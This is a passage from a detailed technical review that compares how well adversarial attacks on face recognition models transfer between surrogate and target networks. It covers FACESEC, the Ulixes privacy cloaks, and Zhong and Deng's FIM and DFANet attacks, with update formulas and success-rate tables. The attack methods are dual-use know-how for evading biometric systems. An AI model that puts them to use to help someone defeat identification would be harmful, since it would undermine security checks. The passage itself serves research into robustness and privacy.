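| One ArcFace model | Another ArcFace model | Training set, training objective and basic design | About 50% |
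| Ensemble of four | FaceNet | Neither factor | 55% |
| Ensemble of four | VGGFace | Neither factor | 26% |

The gap between 94% and 50% is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 photographs. It might reflect the targets, though, because FaceNet could be easier to fool than the ArcFace models. The ensemble test helps check this because it includes FaceNet as a target. Replacing four unrelated surrogates with one that shared FaceNet's architecture raised the success rate from 55% to 94%. Ensembles usually strengthen PGD, so the gain over a single unrelated surrogate was probably larger.

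The figure for ArcFace overstates the effect of shared data alone, because these models have more in common than their data. Even so, about half of the attacks failed. A better test of shared data would use images crafted on an unrelated architecture trained on MS-Celeb-1M, but none of the six models fits that description.

The evidence that sharing an architecture helps transfer comes from one pair of models, and FaceNet may be an unusually favourable case. In the closed-set tests, sharing the architecture produced higher success rates on FaceNet than on any other target, for all four attacks and both dodging and impersonation. VGGFace or ArcFace might show a smaller benefit if a second version of each were trained on a different data set.

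Tong and colleagues also do not state whether FaceNet+ started from random weights or the original FaceNet's weights. If it started from random weights, the 94% shows that PGD attacks can transfer very well between models that share an architecture but no checkpoint. If it started from FaceNet's weights, this experiment has the same flaw as the closed-set one.

If architecture strongly affects transfer, that would complicate tests that use the same attack images for every system. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (2025) introduced RobFace, a set of transferable adversarial faces intended to work with any face recognition system. A system could score worse on such a set simply because it resembles the models used to make the images.

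### Stickers, masks and impersonation

For stickers and masks, sharing an architecture did not clearly help transfer more than sharing training data. Stickers transferred poorly and masks transferred well whichever one the models shared. Tong and colleagues name no such exception for glasses, so sharing an architecture presumably helped somewhat more there.

Stickers transferred far better in the closed-set test, where those crafted on a same-architecture surrogate fooled FaceNet in 92 of 100 attempts. In verification, stickers crafted on the target itself worked 99% to 100% of the time, so the low success rate with a surrogate was due to poor transfer. If FaceNet+ started from random weights, this difference suggests that shared starting weights produced much of the closed-set success. But the two experiments also used different tasks and measures of success, and the closed-set surrogate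 had learned from photographs of the same 100 people as its target.

The mask result provides little evidence about the two factors, because Tong and colleagues again did not test plain masks, and simply covering the lower face could push a match below a strict threshold.

Impersonation avoids this problem, because hiding part of a face is unlikely to make it match one chosen stranger. Tong and colleagues drew 100 pairs of photographs of different people from LFW and tried to make the first photograph in each pair match the second. Accessories crafted on another model, including masks, mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. Those rates are above the 0.1% expected by chance at this threshold, but too low to compare the two factors well. PGD succeeded much more often, and its attacks again transferred more readily between FaceNet and FaceNet+ than between the ArcFace models.

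### Two conflicting rates for accessories

In the single-surrogate tests, glasses and stickers mostly dodged about 20% of the time when crafted on another model. The ensemble test, in which surrogate and target shared neither factor, produced some much higher rates:

| Attack | Rate on VGGFace | Rate on FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Glasses | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Stickers | 0.56 | 0.13 |
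| Masks | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The rate for glasses and stickers averaged 0.51 across these two targets (arithmetic). Ensembles could explain the whole difference only if they helped far more in verification than on closed-set systems. Tong and colleagues measured the benefit of ensembles separately only on closed-set systems, where an ensemble of four raised the rate for glasses and stickers by at most 0.09 over the best single surrogate.

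The choice of targets probably explains part of the difference. The 20% figure describes most pairings among six models, and VGGFace is the target in only 5 of the 30 possible pairings. VGGFace seems especially easy to fool with accessories. In white-box tests, Tong and colleagues optimised one pattern for 20 people at once, and both the glasses and the stickers dodged VGGFace every time. The shared glasses also dodged FaceNet every time, but they dodged the ArcFace models only 62% to 67% of the time. The ensemble test therefore covered VGGFace and FaceNet, the two targets most vulnerable to shared glasses.

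This explanation fits stickers less well, because a pattern can work on many faces and still be closely tied to one model. A sticker pattern shared by 20 people dodged FaceNet 90% of the time in the white-box test, but stickers from the ensemble did so only 13% of the time.

Ordinary recognition errors count as successful dodging here too, but they cannot explain the 54% rate for glasses on FaceNet. When Tong and colleagues used one PGD pattern for five or more people, only 2% of attacks on FaceNet succeeded, so it must have recognised nearly all the unaltered photographs. On VGGFace, such errors could account for a success rate of at most about 26%, the rate for PGD.

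Tong and colleagues conclude from the ensemble rates that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. With neither factor shared, accessory attacks did succeed more often in verification on both targets. PGD attacks succeeded less often, at 0.26 in verification against 0.40 in closed-set recognition for VGGFace, and 0.55 against 0.83 for FaceNet. Success also means different things in the two settings, because dodging a closed-set classifier requires making another person's name score highest, whereas in verification the similarity only has to drop below the threshold.

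### Privacy cloaks as transfer attacks

A privacy cloak is a dodging attack in which a user adds a faint pattern to a photograph before posting it online, so that face recognition software will fail to match it with other pictures of the same person. Cilloni and colleagues call the user the defender and the software's operator the attacker, but technically the user is carrying out a transfer attack, because the user must craft the cloak on an available model without knowing which model the operator uses. *FoggySight* describes a community version in which volunteers upload decoy photographs to protect other people, and reports some protection against a service with unknown internals.

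Ulixes computes its cloaks by reversing a training objective called triplet loss. Triplet loss compares an anchor photograph $a$ with a photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of someone else:

$$L(a,p,n)=\max\left(\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert_2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert_2+m,\ 0\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model that computes embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the anchor is closer to $p$ than to $n$ by at least the margin $m$. Ulixes swaps $p$ and $n$, so reducing the loss moves the anchor away from its own identity.

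Cilloni and colleagues tried five ways of choosing the other photographs. They preferred to use the original photograph as both $p$ and $n$, apart from a negligible offset, so that the embedding moves away from its original position but not towards any particular person. In a trial with 250 photographs, this reduced the share of matching pairs that FaceNet recognised from 91% to 8.4%.

### The Ulixes matrix

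To measure transfer, Cilloni and colleagues used each of five models to cloak the LFW photographs, then tested the cloaked photographs on all five. They state the training set only for the two FaceNet models. They cite the VGGFace2 paper for the ResNet50 version of VGGFace and the earlier VGGFace paper for the VGG-16 version. These citations suggest the training sets below.

| Model | Architecture | Training set |
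|---|---|---|
| FaceNet-V | FaceNet | VGGFace2 |
| FaceNet-C | FaceNet | CASIA-WebFace |
| VGGFace-R | ResNet50 | Probably VGGFace2 |
| VGGFace-16 | VGG-16 | Probably VGGFace |
| DeepFace | DeepFace | Not stated |

The next table shows the percentage drop in each target's verification performance. Each column corresponds to the model used to make the cloaks, and the diagonal shows the white-box results.

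| Target | FaceNet-V | FaceNet-C | VGGFace-R | VGGFace-16 | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet-V | 76 | 76 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| FaceNet-C | 76 | 76 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VGGFace-R | 6 | 6 | 27 | 29 | 2 |
| VGGFace-16 | 6 | 6 | 27 | 29 | 2 |
| DeepFace | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 32 |

Cilloni and colleagues describe these figures as decreases in verification accuracy, but 76% seems too large for that. It would leave FaceNet with an accuracy of about 24%, while a system that rejected every pair would still score 50%, because half the LFW pairs show different people.

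In a separate Ulixes test of FaceNet, cloaking lowered accuracy from 99.01% to 61.75%. If FaceNet still rejected nearly all pairs of different people, the share of matching pairs it accepted must have fallen from about 98% to 23.5%, a relative drop of 76%. The matrix therefore probably shows the proportion of correct matches lost, which is close to a dodging success rate.

A more serious problem is that the two FaceNet rows are identical, as are the two VGGFace rows. The rows in each pair also match in five further columns, which cover three kinds of ensemble and two other cloaking systems, so all 20 pairs of figures are the same. Separately trained networks would normally differ by at least a point somewhere, especially two as different as ResNet50 and VGG-16.

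The transferred cloaks were also suspiciously strong. Cloaks made on one FaceNet model worked exactly as well on the other as that model's own cloaks. Cloaks made on VGGFace-16 did slightly better against VGGFace-R than VGGFace-R's own, at 29% against 27%. Cilloni and colleagues do not explain the identical rows. They may have averaged or copied results within each family, or tested the same weights twice by mistake. If so, the high figures within families would not reliably measure transfer.

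### Does sharing either factor suffice?

Cilloni and colleagues report good transfer between FaceNet models trained on different data and between VGGFace models with different architectures, but little or none between unrelated models. If its figures are sound, the FaceNet result would support the claim that sharing an architecture is enough for transfer. The VGGFace result does not show that sharing training data is enough, because the two VGGFace models probably learned from different data sets despite their shared name.

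The matrix also contains a more direct test of shared training data. FaceNet-V and VGGFace-R were probably both trained on VGGFace2, yet FaceNet-V's cloaks reduced VGGFace-R's performance by only 6%. Cloaks from FaceNet-C, which was trained on CASIA-WebFace, reduced it by the same amount. VGGFace-R's cloaks reduced the performance of each FaceNet model by 7%. These figures suggest no benefit from sharing a training set, although the identical rows weaken this finding too.

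Image size is another possible cause of the divide between families. FaceNet takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, and Cilloni and colleagues note that resizing images for a different model could damage a cloak. If models in the same family take the same image size, cloaks transferred between them would avoid this damage, and part of the apparent benefit of a shared architecture would come from the shared image size.

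The matrix may also understate how well images transfer between unrelated models. Ulixes is designed to make cloaks that people will not notice, and an early version changed pixel values by an average of less than 2 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. FACESEC's PGD attack could change each value by up to 8 levels. Szegedy and colleagues found that larger changes to images of handwritten digits transferred much better, so weaker cloaks may be one reason why Ulixes lost much more of its effect between unrelated models than FACESEC's attack did.

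FACESEC and Ulixes both found that attacks transfer very well between FaceNet models trained on different data. But both compared a version trained on CASIA-WebFace with one trained on VGGFace2, so their agreement doesn't show that the finding holds for other architectures.

### Combining surrogates

Cilloni and colleagues also combined cloaks from several models, leaving out the model under test. Their three methods lowered DeepFace's performance by 28% to 30%, close to the 32% from cloaks made with DeepFace itself, whereas cloaks from any single surrogate lowered it by no more than 2%. An ensemble can apparently make up for a lack of similarity. The ensembles lowered the FaceNet models' performance by 44% to 55%, but the surrogates may have included the other FaceNet model, which would have given those attacks access to the target's architecture.

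The ensemble cloaks also changed the photographs more. Cilloni and colleagues treat a structural difference of 0.2 as the limit of visibility. Cloaks from one model averaged about 0.01, those from the ensemble method of Liu and colleagues averaged 0.05, and those made by adding several cloaks together averaged 0.1. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from larger changes.

But larger changes are not enough by themselves. Face-Off, an earlier cloaking system that leaves clearly visible patterns, lowered performance by only 3% to 6% on the five models. Fawkes, another earlier system, lowered it by 2% to 3%, but Fawkes is meant to corrupt the photographs used to train a recogniser, and this test did not allow that.

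## Changing one factor at a time: Zhong and Deng's three experiments

FACESEC and Ulixes mostly used models released by others, so a surrogate and its target often differed in several ways at once. Zhong and Deng trained their own networks and ran three experiments, changing only the training set in the first, only the loss function (the quantity minimised in training) in the second, and only the architecture in the third. This separates the factors more cleanly.

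On average, attacks transferred worst between different architectures. The pattern was different for one network that was used in all three experiments. Attacks made on it transferred worst to models with different training data, and attacks aimed at it transferred worst from models with a different loss. Much of the variation came from how good a surrogate each network was in general, regardless of how closely it resembled a particular target.

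### Ten networks and 10,000 pairs

| Experiment | Versions compared | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | CASIA-WebFace, IMDb-Face, VGGFace2, MS-Celeb-1M | ResNet-50, softmax loss |
| Loss function | Softmax, triplet, CosFace, ArcFace | ResNet-50, CASIA-WebFace |
| Architecture | ResNet-50, SENet-50, MobileNet, Inception-ResNet | CASIA-WebFace, softmax loss |

All three experiments include the same ResNet-50, trained on CASIA-WebFace (WebFace for short) with softmax loss and called the common model below. The experiments used ten different networks in total, all of which scored between 99.1% and 99.6% on LFW, so none was a poor recogniser. Each attack used a single surrogate, which avoids FACESEC's imbalance between one surrogate and four.

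Zhong and Deng tested only digital impersonation, because targeted attacks are harder to transfer. They took 100 photographs from MS-Celeb-1M to alter and 100 from VGGFace2 to imitate, and combined them into 10,000 pairs that the models originally classified as different people. An attack could change each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255, slightly more than FACESEC's 8. The attack succeeded if the target model accepted the pair as a match at a false acceptance rate of 0.001.

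Every photograph appears in 100 of the 10,000 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The margin of error for each rate is therefore larger than the roughly one percentage point it would be with independent pairs.

### The feature iterative method

The basic attack is the feature iterative method (FIM), which works on embeddings and needs no identity labels. If $F$ gives a photograph's embedding, $x^n$ is the altered image after $n$ rounds and $x_t$ is the photograph to imitate, each round computes

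$$x^{n+1} = C\left(x^{n} - \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{n}} \lVert F(x^{n}) - F(x_t)\rVert_2\right)\right)$$

This is PGD's impersonation step applied to the distance between embeddings, except that the attacker starts from the original photograph without adding random noise. Each pixel value moves by one level per round, and the function $C$ keeps it within 10 levels of its original value and between 0 and 255.

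Zhong and Deng ran the attack for 13 rounds. A value pushed in the same direction every round reaches its limit after ten, so the attack can change little more by the end.

The method came from work on defence. Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, used it to find weak points in a network during training, then penalised the network for them. That version minimises the squared distance, but the gradient has the same sign, so the steps are identical.

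### DFANet and the combined attack

FIM can overfit to its surrogate. When Zhong and Deng tracked 100 pairs through the attack, the distance in the surrogate kept falling, but a gap remained between that distance and the distances in three other models. To reduce this overfitting, their dropout face attacking network (DFANet) makes small random changes to the surrogate in every round.

A convolutional layer turns its input into a grid of numbers, $o_i$, that records where certain visual patterns occur. DFANet multiplies this grid, entry by entry, by a random mask $M_i$:

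$$\tilde{o}_i = M_i \odot o_i$$

Each entry of the mask is zero with probability $p_d$, the drop rate, and one otherwise. In each round, the attacker draws new masks for the convolutional layers, passes both photographs through the masked network, and uses the same masks to compute the gradient. Over many rounds, the image has to work on many slightly impaired copies of the surrogate, which gives some of the benefit of an ensemble without training more models.

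Transfer first rose and then fell as Zhong and Deng increased the dropout rate, and the best rate varied by architecture. They used 0.1 for ResNet-50 and SENet-50, 0.05 for Inception-ResNet and 0.025 for MobileNet, with up to 1,500 rounds. More rounds alone would not have helped FIM, since its success on images made with the common model hardly changed between 13 and 1,500 rounds.

The full attack, DFANet-DI-M-FIM, also uses momentum (M) and diverse inputs (DI). With diverse inputs, the attacker randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before computing each gradient, so that the change does not depend on exact pixel positions. In a later test with a different surrogate, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) again found that DFANet outperformed FIM, by 61.2% to 39.2% on one target.

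### Results when only one factor differs

The tables below give FIM's success rates in percent, with surrogates in rows and targets in columns. The means are calculated from Zhong and Deng's figures.

Only the training set differs:

| Surrogate | WebFace | IMDb-Face | VGGFace2 | MS-Celeb-1M | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | – | 11.1 | 7.3 | 5.0 | *7.8* |
| IMDb-Face | 30.9 | – | 15.7 | 12.7 | *19.8* |
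| VGGFace2 | 66.0 | 53.9 | – | 32.2 | *50.7* |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 36.4 | 37.6 | 25.2 | – | *33.1* |
| *Mean* | *44.4* | *34.2* | *16.1* | *16.6* | *27.8* |

Only the loss function differs:

| Surrogate | Softmax | Triplet | CosFace | ArcFace | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 9.9 | 20.7 | 24.4 | *18.3* |
| Triplet | 27.2 | – | 57.8 | 61.3 | *48.8* |
| CosFace | 11.8 | 14.1 | – | 31.6 | *19.2* |
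| ArcFace | 6.4 | 7.9 | 16.9 | – | *10.4* |
| *Mean* | *15.1* | *10.7* | *31.8* | *39.1* | *24.2* |

Only the architecture differs:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | SENet-50 | MobileNet | Inception-ResNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 39.9 | 13.5 | 11.6 | *21.7* |
| SENet-50 | 52.1 | – | 18.5 | 15.3 | *28.6* |
| MobileNet | 12.9 | 12.8 | – | 4.2 | *10.0* |
| Inception-ResNet | 18.5 | 17.8 | 9.3 | – | *15.2* |
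| *Mean* | *27.9* | *23.5* | *13.8* | *10.4* | *18.9* |

A lower mean success rate indicates that changing the factor reduces the attack's success more. By that measure, architecture matters most, at 18.9%, followed by loss at 24.2% and training data at 27.8%. But the range within each table is much wider than the differences between these three means. When only the training set differs, success rates range from 5% to 66%.

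The three means also come from different sets of networks. Every surrogate in the loss and architecture experiments was trained on WebFace, the dataset that produced the weakest surrogate in the first table. The training-data experiment also includes surrogates trained on VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M, which raise its mean.

### The common model in both directions

Looking only at pairs that include the common model removes this imbalance, because every comparison then starts from the same network and changes one thing about it.

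| FIM success rate (arithmetic) | Training set differs | Loss differs | Architecture differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve pairings | 27.8% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| Common model as surrogate | 7.8% | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| Common model as target | 44.4% | 15.1% | 27.9% |
| Average of the two directions | 26.1% | 16.7% | 24.8% |

When the common model was the surrogate, the overall order reversed, and its adversarial images fooled targets with a different architecture nearly three times as often as targets with different training data. By contrast, FACESEC, by Tong and colleagues, found that sharing the architecture helped transfer far more than sharing the training data.

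When the common model was the target, the results followed the same order as FACESEC's. Attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time when the surrogate differed from the target only in training data, and 27.9% of the time when it differed only in architecture. This is the closer of the two comparisons, because FACESEC also fixed the target and varied the surrogate, as an attacker would.

Similarity alone cannot explain these reversals. Attacks from the VGGFace2 model to the WebFace model succeeded 66% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded 7% of the time. The overlap between two training sets is the same whichever way the attack runs, so no measure of it can predict this ninefold difference.

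Some of the asymmetry comes from the targets. Each target's threshold applies to every attack on it and rests on only about three wrongly accepted LFW pairs, so chance could make a whole column of rates too high or too low. Comparing rates within a column is therefore safer than comparing them across columns.

Averaging the two transfer directions reduces the influence of advantages that appear in only one direction. On average, changing the data and changing the architecture reduce transfer by about the same amount, and changing the loss reduces it more. Each factor's average uses only three partner models, which is too few to establish a ranking.

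### A good surrogate and a similar one

Against every target, VGGFace2 was the best training set for a surrogate, followed by MS-Celeb-1M, IMDb-Face and WebFace. The rankings, from best to worst, of losses (triplet, CosFace, softmax, ArcFace) and architectures (SENet-50, ResNet-50, Inception-ResNet, MobileNet) were also the same for every target. If resemblance between particular surrogates and targets had decided most of the results, the best surrogate would have varied with the target.

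Zhong and Deng list the size and source of each training set, which allows a rough check on what makes one better than another:

| Training set | Photographs | People | Photographs per person (arithmetic) | Source | FIM success as surrogate (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 0.49 million | 10,575 | 46 | IMDb | 7.8% |
| IMDb-Face | 1.4 million | 51,348 | 27 | IMDb | 19.8% |
| VGGFace2 | 3.3 million | 9,131 | 361 | Search engine | 50.7% |
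| MS-Celeb-1M | 3.8 million | 84,164 | 45 | Search engine | 33.1% |

Networks trained on the two larger sets made better surrogates than those trained on the two smaller ones. But VGGFace2 beat the slightly larger MS-Celeb-1M, so size does not fully explain the results. VGGFace2 has the fewest people of the four sets but about eight times as many photographs of each person as MS-Celeb-1M, with wide variation in pose, age and lighting. A network trained on it might learn features that are more consistent across images of one person, and other networks might share more of those features. Four training sets are too few to test this.

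Overlap seems to have mattered less. WebFace and IMDb-Face were both collected from IMDb, so they probably have many actors in common. Yet the IMDb-Face model was the worst of the three surrogates against the WebFace model, at 30.9%, while the VGGFace2 model, whose training photographs were collected through a search engine, reached 66.0%. An attacker may thus do better with a large and varied collection of other photographs than with a small collection closer to the target's own.

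Recognition accuracy does not identify good surrogates either. In the loss experiment, the ArcFace model was almost tied for the highest LFW accuracy, at 99.52%, but was the worst surrogate. In the architecture experiment, SENet-50 was the best surrogate, although its accuracy of 99.13% was lower than ResNet-50's and Inception-ResNet's.

### Photographs from two of the training sets

The choice of test photographs may have made VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M look like better training sets than they are. These two sets produced the best surrogates, but they also supplied the test photographs: the faces to imitate came from VGGFace2 and the photographs to alter came from MS-Celeb-1M. If Zhong and Deng trained on everything in the sets they list, the VGGFace2 model had already learned to recognise the people being imitated, possibly from the same photographs.

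Their test of label-based attacks gives some indirect evidence. These attacks push an image towards the training identity that the surrogate assigns to the imitated photograph. That identity can be correct only if the person is in the surrogate's training data; otherwise it is a lookalike. Moving from labels to embedding distances should therefore help most when the person is not in that data.

| Surrogate's training set | Label-based attack, repeated steps | FIM | Ratio |
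|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 1.5% | 7.8% | 5.3 |
| IMDb-Face | 2.9% | 19.8% | 6.9 |
| VGGFace2 | 25.3% | 50.7% | 2.0 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 15.1% | 33.1% | 2.2 |

The calculated means and ratios follow that pattern. They do not prove that familiarity with the faces also helps FIM, and the better surrogates had less room to improve. But the bias could also affect the target models. It may be harder to make a model misidentify a stranger as someone it was trained to distinguish from thousands of others, which would help explain why the VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M models were the two hardest targets.

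Both effects would exaggerate the difference between directions in the first table. They would also make the common model's 7.8% as a surrogate too low and its 44.4% as a target too high. Taking all the photographs from a fifth collection would have avoided the problem. The loss and architecture experiments are less prone to it because all their networks were trained on WebFace.

### Loss as a third factor

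FACESEC does not treat the loss function as a separate factor, although its public models use different loss functions. Zhong and Deng's results suggest that the loss function can matter as much as the other two factors.

Of the four losses, softmax loss trains the network to give a high probability to the right person in the training set, while triplet loss, which Ulixes reversed to make its cloaks, compares distances between photographs directly. CosFace and ArcFace are modified softmax losses that score each identity by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and a vector learned for that identity. For the correct identity, CosFace replaces $\cos\theta$ with $\cos\theta - m$ and ArcFace replaces it with $\cos(\theta + m)$. The margin $m$ makes a high score for the correct identity harder to reach, so the network has to place photographs of the same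 person closer together.

CosFace and ArcFace are thus closely related, and attacks transferred between them at rates of 31.6% and 16.9%. Attacks made on the triplet model, which was trained quite differently, fooled them far more often, at 57.8% and 61.3%. Attacks made on CosFace and ArcFace fooled the triplet model only 14.1% and 7.9% of the time. Training a surrogate with the target's loss is evidently not always the attacker's best choice.

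The networks trained with the two margin losses were also the easiest to attack, with average success rates of 31.8% and 39.1%, compared with 15.1% for softmax and 10.7% for triplet. The experiment used one trained network per loss, so some of these differences may be due to the particular networks rather than the losses.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*, compared the effects of loss and architecture across more models. They trained six architectures with softmax loss and five versions of IResNet50 with different losses, all on MS-Celeb-1M, and added four public models. They concluded that architecture affects robustness more than loss does, and that CosFace and ArcFace have no consistent effect.

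This agrees with the averages over all twelve pairings in Zhong and Deng's experiments, but not with the results for the common model, where changing the loss reduced transfer more in both directions. Yang and colleagues' measure of robustness is broader than transfer because it also includes how much change a white-box attack needs. They also chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the test set rather than to give a fixed false acceptance rate, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable.

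Yang and colleagues also report that adversarial images made on IResNet50 models transferred better to other face models than images made on different networks did. This is further evidence that some networks are better surrogates in general. Because every network they trained used MS-Celeb-1M, their comparison does not show how much shared training data helps.

### How different the architectures were

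The architecture results depend heavily on one pair, ResNet-50 and SENet-50. The two models have the same number of layers and the same basic building block, but SENet-50 adds small modules that strengthen or weaken groups of features according to the image. Attacks between these two succeeded 39.9% and 52.1% of the time, while no other pairing in the experiment exceeded 18.5%.

They succeeded partly because they were good surrogates in general, as they were also the two best against the other targets. SENet-50 succeeded twice as often as Inception-ResNet against MobileNet, and 2.8 times as often against ResNet-50 (my calculation). The increase from 2.0 to 2.8 roughly indicates how much SENet-50's close relationship to ResNet-50 helped. Yang and colleagues also found good transfer within families of similar architectures.

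Which factor reduces transfer most when changed depends on whether SENet-50 counts as a different architecture. Without SENet-50, the common model's success rate across architectures falls from 21.7% to 12.5% when it is the surrogate, and from 27.9% to 15.7% when it is the target. The two lower rates average 14.1%, well below the 26.1% for a different training set and slightly below the 16.7% for a different loss (arithmetic). Changing the architecture then reduces transfer the most, as Yang and colleagues and FACESEC suggest it would.

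One result still holds after the exclusion, which is that the common model, used as a surrogate, did worse against targets with other training sets (7.8%) than against the two unrelated architectures (12.5%). But all the targets with other training sets were trained on larger collections than WebFace, and the test photographs came from two of those collections, so the difference may be due more to WebFace than to training data in general.

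### Stronger attacks, smaller differences

The choice of attack also changes the comparison. Each row of the next table adds one technique to the row above (all means are arithmetic).

| Attack | All pairings: data / loss / architecture differs | Common model as surrogate: data / loss / architecture differs |
|---|---|---|
| FIM | 27.8% / 24.2% / 18.9% | 7.8% / 18.3% / 21.7% |
| With momentum | 39.1% / 39.2% / 37.1% | 21.2% / 37.5% / 41.0% |
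| With diverse inputs | 78.7% / 85.6% / 81.9% | 66.1% / 82.2% / 87.0% |
| With DFANet | 88.3% / 90.7% / 88.5% | 78.0% / 88.9% / 93.4% |

Across all pairings, the difference between the three factors shrinks from 9 points to about 2, and momentum alone closes most of that gap. A ranking of the factors based on FIM's averages would therefore not hold for an attacker using better methods. Diverse inputs produced the largest increase in success, and DFANet then improved all 36 pairings.

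From the common surrogate, FIM fooled targets with a different architecture 2.8 times as often as targets with different training data. For the full attack, the ratio fell to 1.2, but the difference grew slightly, from 14 to 15 percentage points. The full attack failed on 22% of pairs when the training set differed and on 7% when the architecture did, so it did not eliminate the weakness of WebFace as a training set for surrogates.

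When the common model was the target, the full attack succeeded 95.0% of the time across training sets, 85.6% across losses and 93.5% across architectures. These high rates leave little room to see the effect of any factor. But images made with MobileNet fooled Inception-ResNet only 64.8% of the time, and those made with the common model fooled the MS-Celeb-1M model only 64.0% of the time.

Dropout helped some surrogates more than others. Added to plain FIM, it raised ResNet-50's average across architectures from 21.7% to 70.8%, but MobileNet's only from 10.0% to 28.1%. If the experiments had used only FIM with dropout, without momentum or diverse inputs, changing the architecture would clearly have appeared to reduce transfer the most, with an average of 48.1% against 63.5% for data and 64.4% for loss.

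### The missing twin

Zhong and Deng report no attack between two networks with the same training set, loss and architecture but different random starting weights. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of each drop in success comes from the changed factor and how much from retraining alone. If a retrained copy of the common model were fooled only 40% of the time, SENet-50's 39.9% would mean that its extra modules had almost no effect on the attack's success. If the copy were fooled 90% of the time, the modules would account for most of the failures.

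*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes the kind of experiment needed, though outside face recognition. It uses 102 classifiers that share an architecture and training set and differ only in their random starting weights. Two serve as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. Training two or three copies of each face model from different starting weights would show how much Zhong and Deng's rates vary by chance, and whether the triplet model, for example, is a good surrogate because of its loss or because of a lucky training run.

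Each surrogate-target pair in the three experiments differs in at most one factor. An outsider's surrogate would usually differ from the target in all three. The resulting losses in transfer might add up, or a large change in one factor might reduce transfer so much that the others have little further effect. Zhong and Deng also tried their attacks on Face++, a commercial service, and used them to build TALFW, a public set of altered LFW photographs. But because the design of Face++ is secret, we can't tell how many factors differ between it and the surrogate.

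## The four-model benchmark used in recent attack papers

Zhong and Deng trained their own networks, so they knew how the networks differed. Many later researchers measure transfer among four pretrained face recognition models: IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Attacks transfer between two of these models far more often than between any other pair, although the two have different architectures. The likely reason is their training, which the researchers who use them have barely documented.

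### Where the models came from

The benchmark goes back to *Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which used the four models to test adversarial eye shadow. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, 2022) adopted *Adv-Makeup*'s match thresholds for a second makeup attack, and the notes to its code (CGCL-codes, *AMT-GAN*, 2022) credit *Adv-Makeup* for the models. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters Augmentation* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024) later used the same four models.

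Yin and colleagues introduce the models with little more than their names. Zhou and colleagues cite a paper for each design but give no training set or loss, so only the architectures are reasonably clear:

| Model | Architecture | Clues to training set and loss |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | Residual network, 152 layers | A public library trains this design on MS-Celeb-1M |
| IRSE50 | Residual network, 50 layers, with the extra modules found in SENet-50 | The same library offers this design |
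| FaceNet | FaceNet | Public versions exist for CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2 |
| MobileFace | Small network meant for phones | Zhou and colleagues cite the ArcFace paper |

Zhao's *face.evoLVe* library builds networks named IR_152 and IR_SE_50 from the same code. Zhao pretrains the library's models on MS-Celeb-1M and uses an ArcFace final layer in the sample settings. If the benchmark's two residual models came from this library, they probably share a training set and perhaps a loss, but the matching names are weak evidence that they did. The citation of *ArcFace* for MobileFace suggests that the model was trained with the ArcFace loss but does not establish it. The name FaceNet does not identify a training set.

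| Pair | Architecture | Training set and loss |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 and IRSE50 | Same family, different depth and modules | Perhaps shared |
| IRSE50 and MobileFace | Different | Undocumented |
| IR152 and MobileFace | Different | Undocumented |
| FaceNet and any of the others | Different | Undocumented |

### Twelve attacks among four models

Zhou and colleagues tested digital impersonation with the same perturbation limit (10 levels per pixel value) and false acceptance rate (0.001) as Zhong and Deng. Yin and colleagues used a false acceptance rate of 0.01, as did Hu, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those from the other two papers.

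FIM is Zhong and Deng's basic attack on embeddings. The next table gives its success rates in percent on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality face photographs. Surrogates are in rows and targets in columns.

| Surrogate | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Mean (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | – | 39.2 | 14.1 | 12.6 | *22.0* |
| IRSE50 | 36.3 | – | 16.2 | 80.5 | *44.3* |
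| FaceNet | 10.7 | 16.5 | – | 9.6 | *12.3* |
| MobileFace | 7.2 | 69.0 | 8.0 | – | *28.1* |

Attacks between IRSE50 and MobileFace succeeded 80.5% of the time in one direction and 69.0% in the other. Attacks between the two residual networks, which have the most similar architectures, succeeded only 39.2% and 36.3% of the time, and no other pairing exceeded 16.5%. The pattern was the same on LFW photographs, where attacks between IRSE50 and MobileFace succeeded 79.1% and 73.4% of the time.

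The ranking of surrogates depends on the target here, unlike in Zhong and Deng's experiments. MobileFace was the worst surrogate against IR152 and FaceNet but the best against IRSE50. MobileFace was not an easy target in general, since images made on IR152 and FaceNet fooled it less often than they fooled any other model. IRSE50 and MobileFace must therefore share some property that affects the attack.

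A shared training set and loss may not be enough to explain why attacks transfer between the benchmark pair. Zhong and Deng's SENet-50 and MobileNet, a comparable pair of large and small networks, shared both, yet attacks transferred between them only 18.5% and 12.8% of the time, depending on the direction. The benchmark pair may also share details such as how the software crops and aligns faces, or may use a loss that makes transfer easier, possibly ArcFace, since the ArcFace model was the easiest target in Zhong and Deng's loss experiment.

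As in Ulixes, resizing may partly explain FaceNet's isolation, because Zhao's sample settings use images of 112 by 112 pixels, smaller than FaceNet's.

### Targets trained to resist attack

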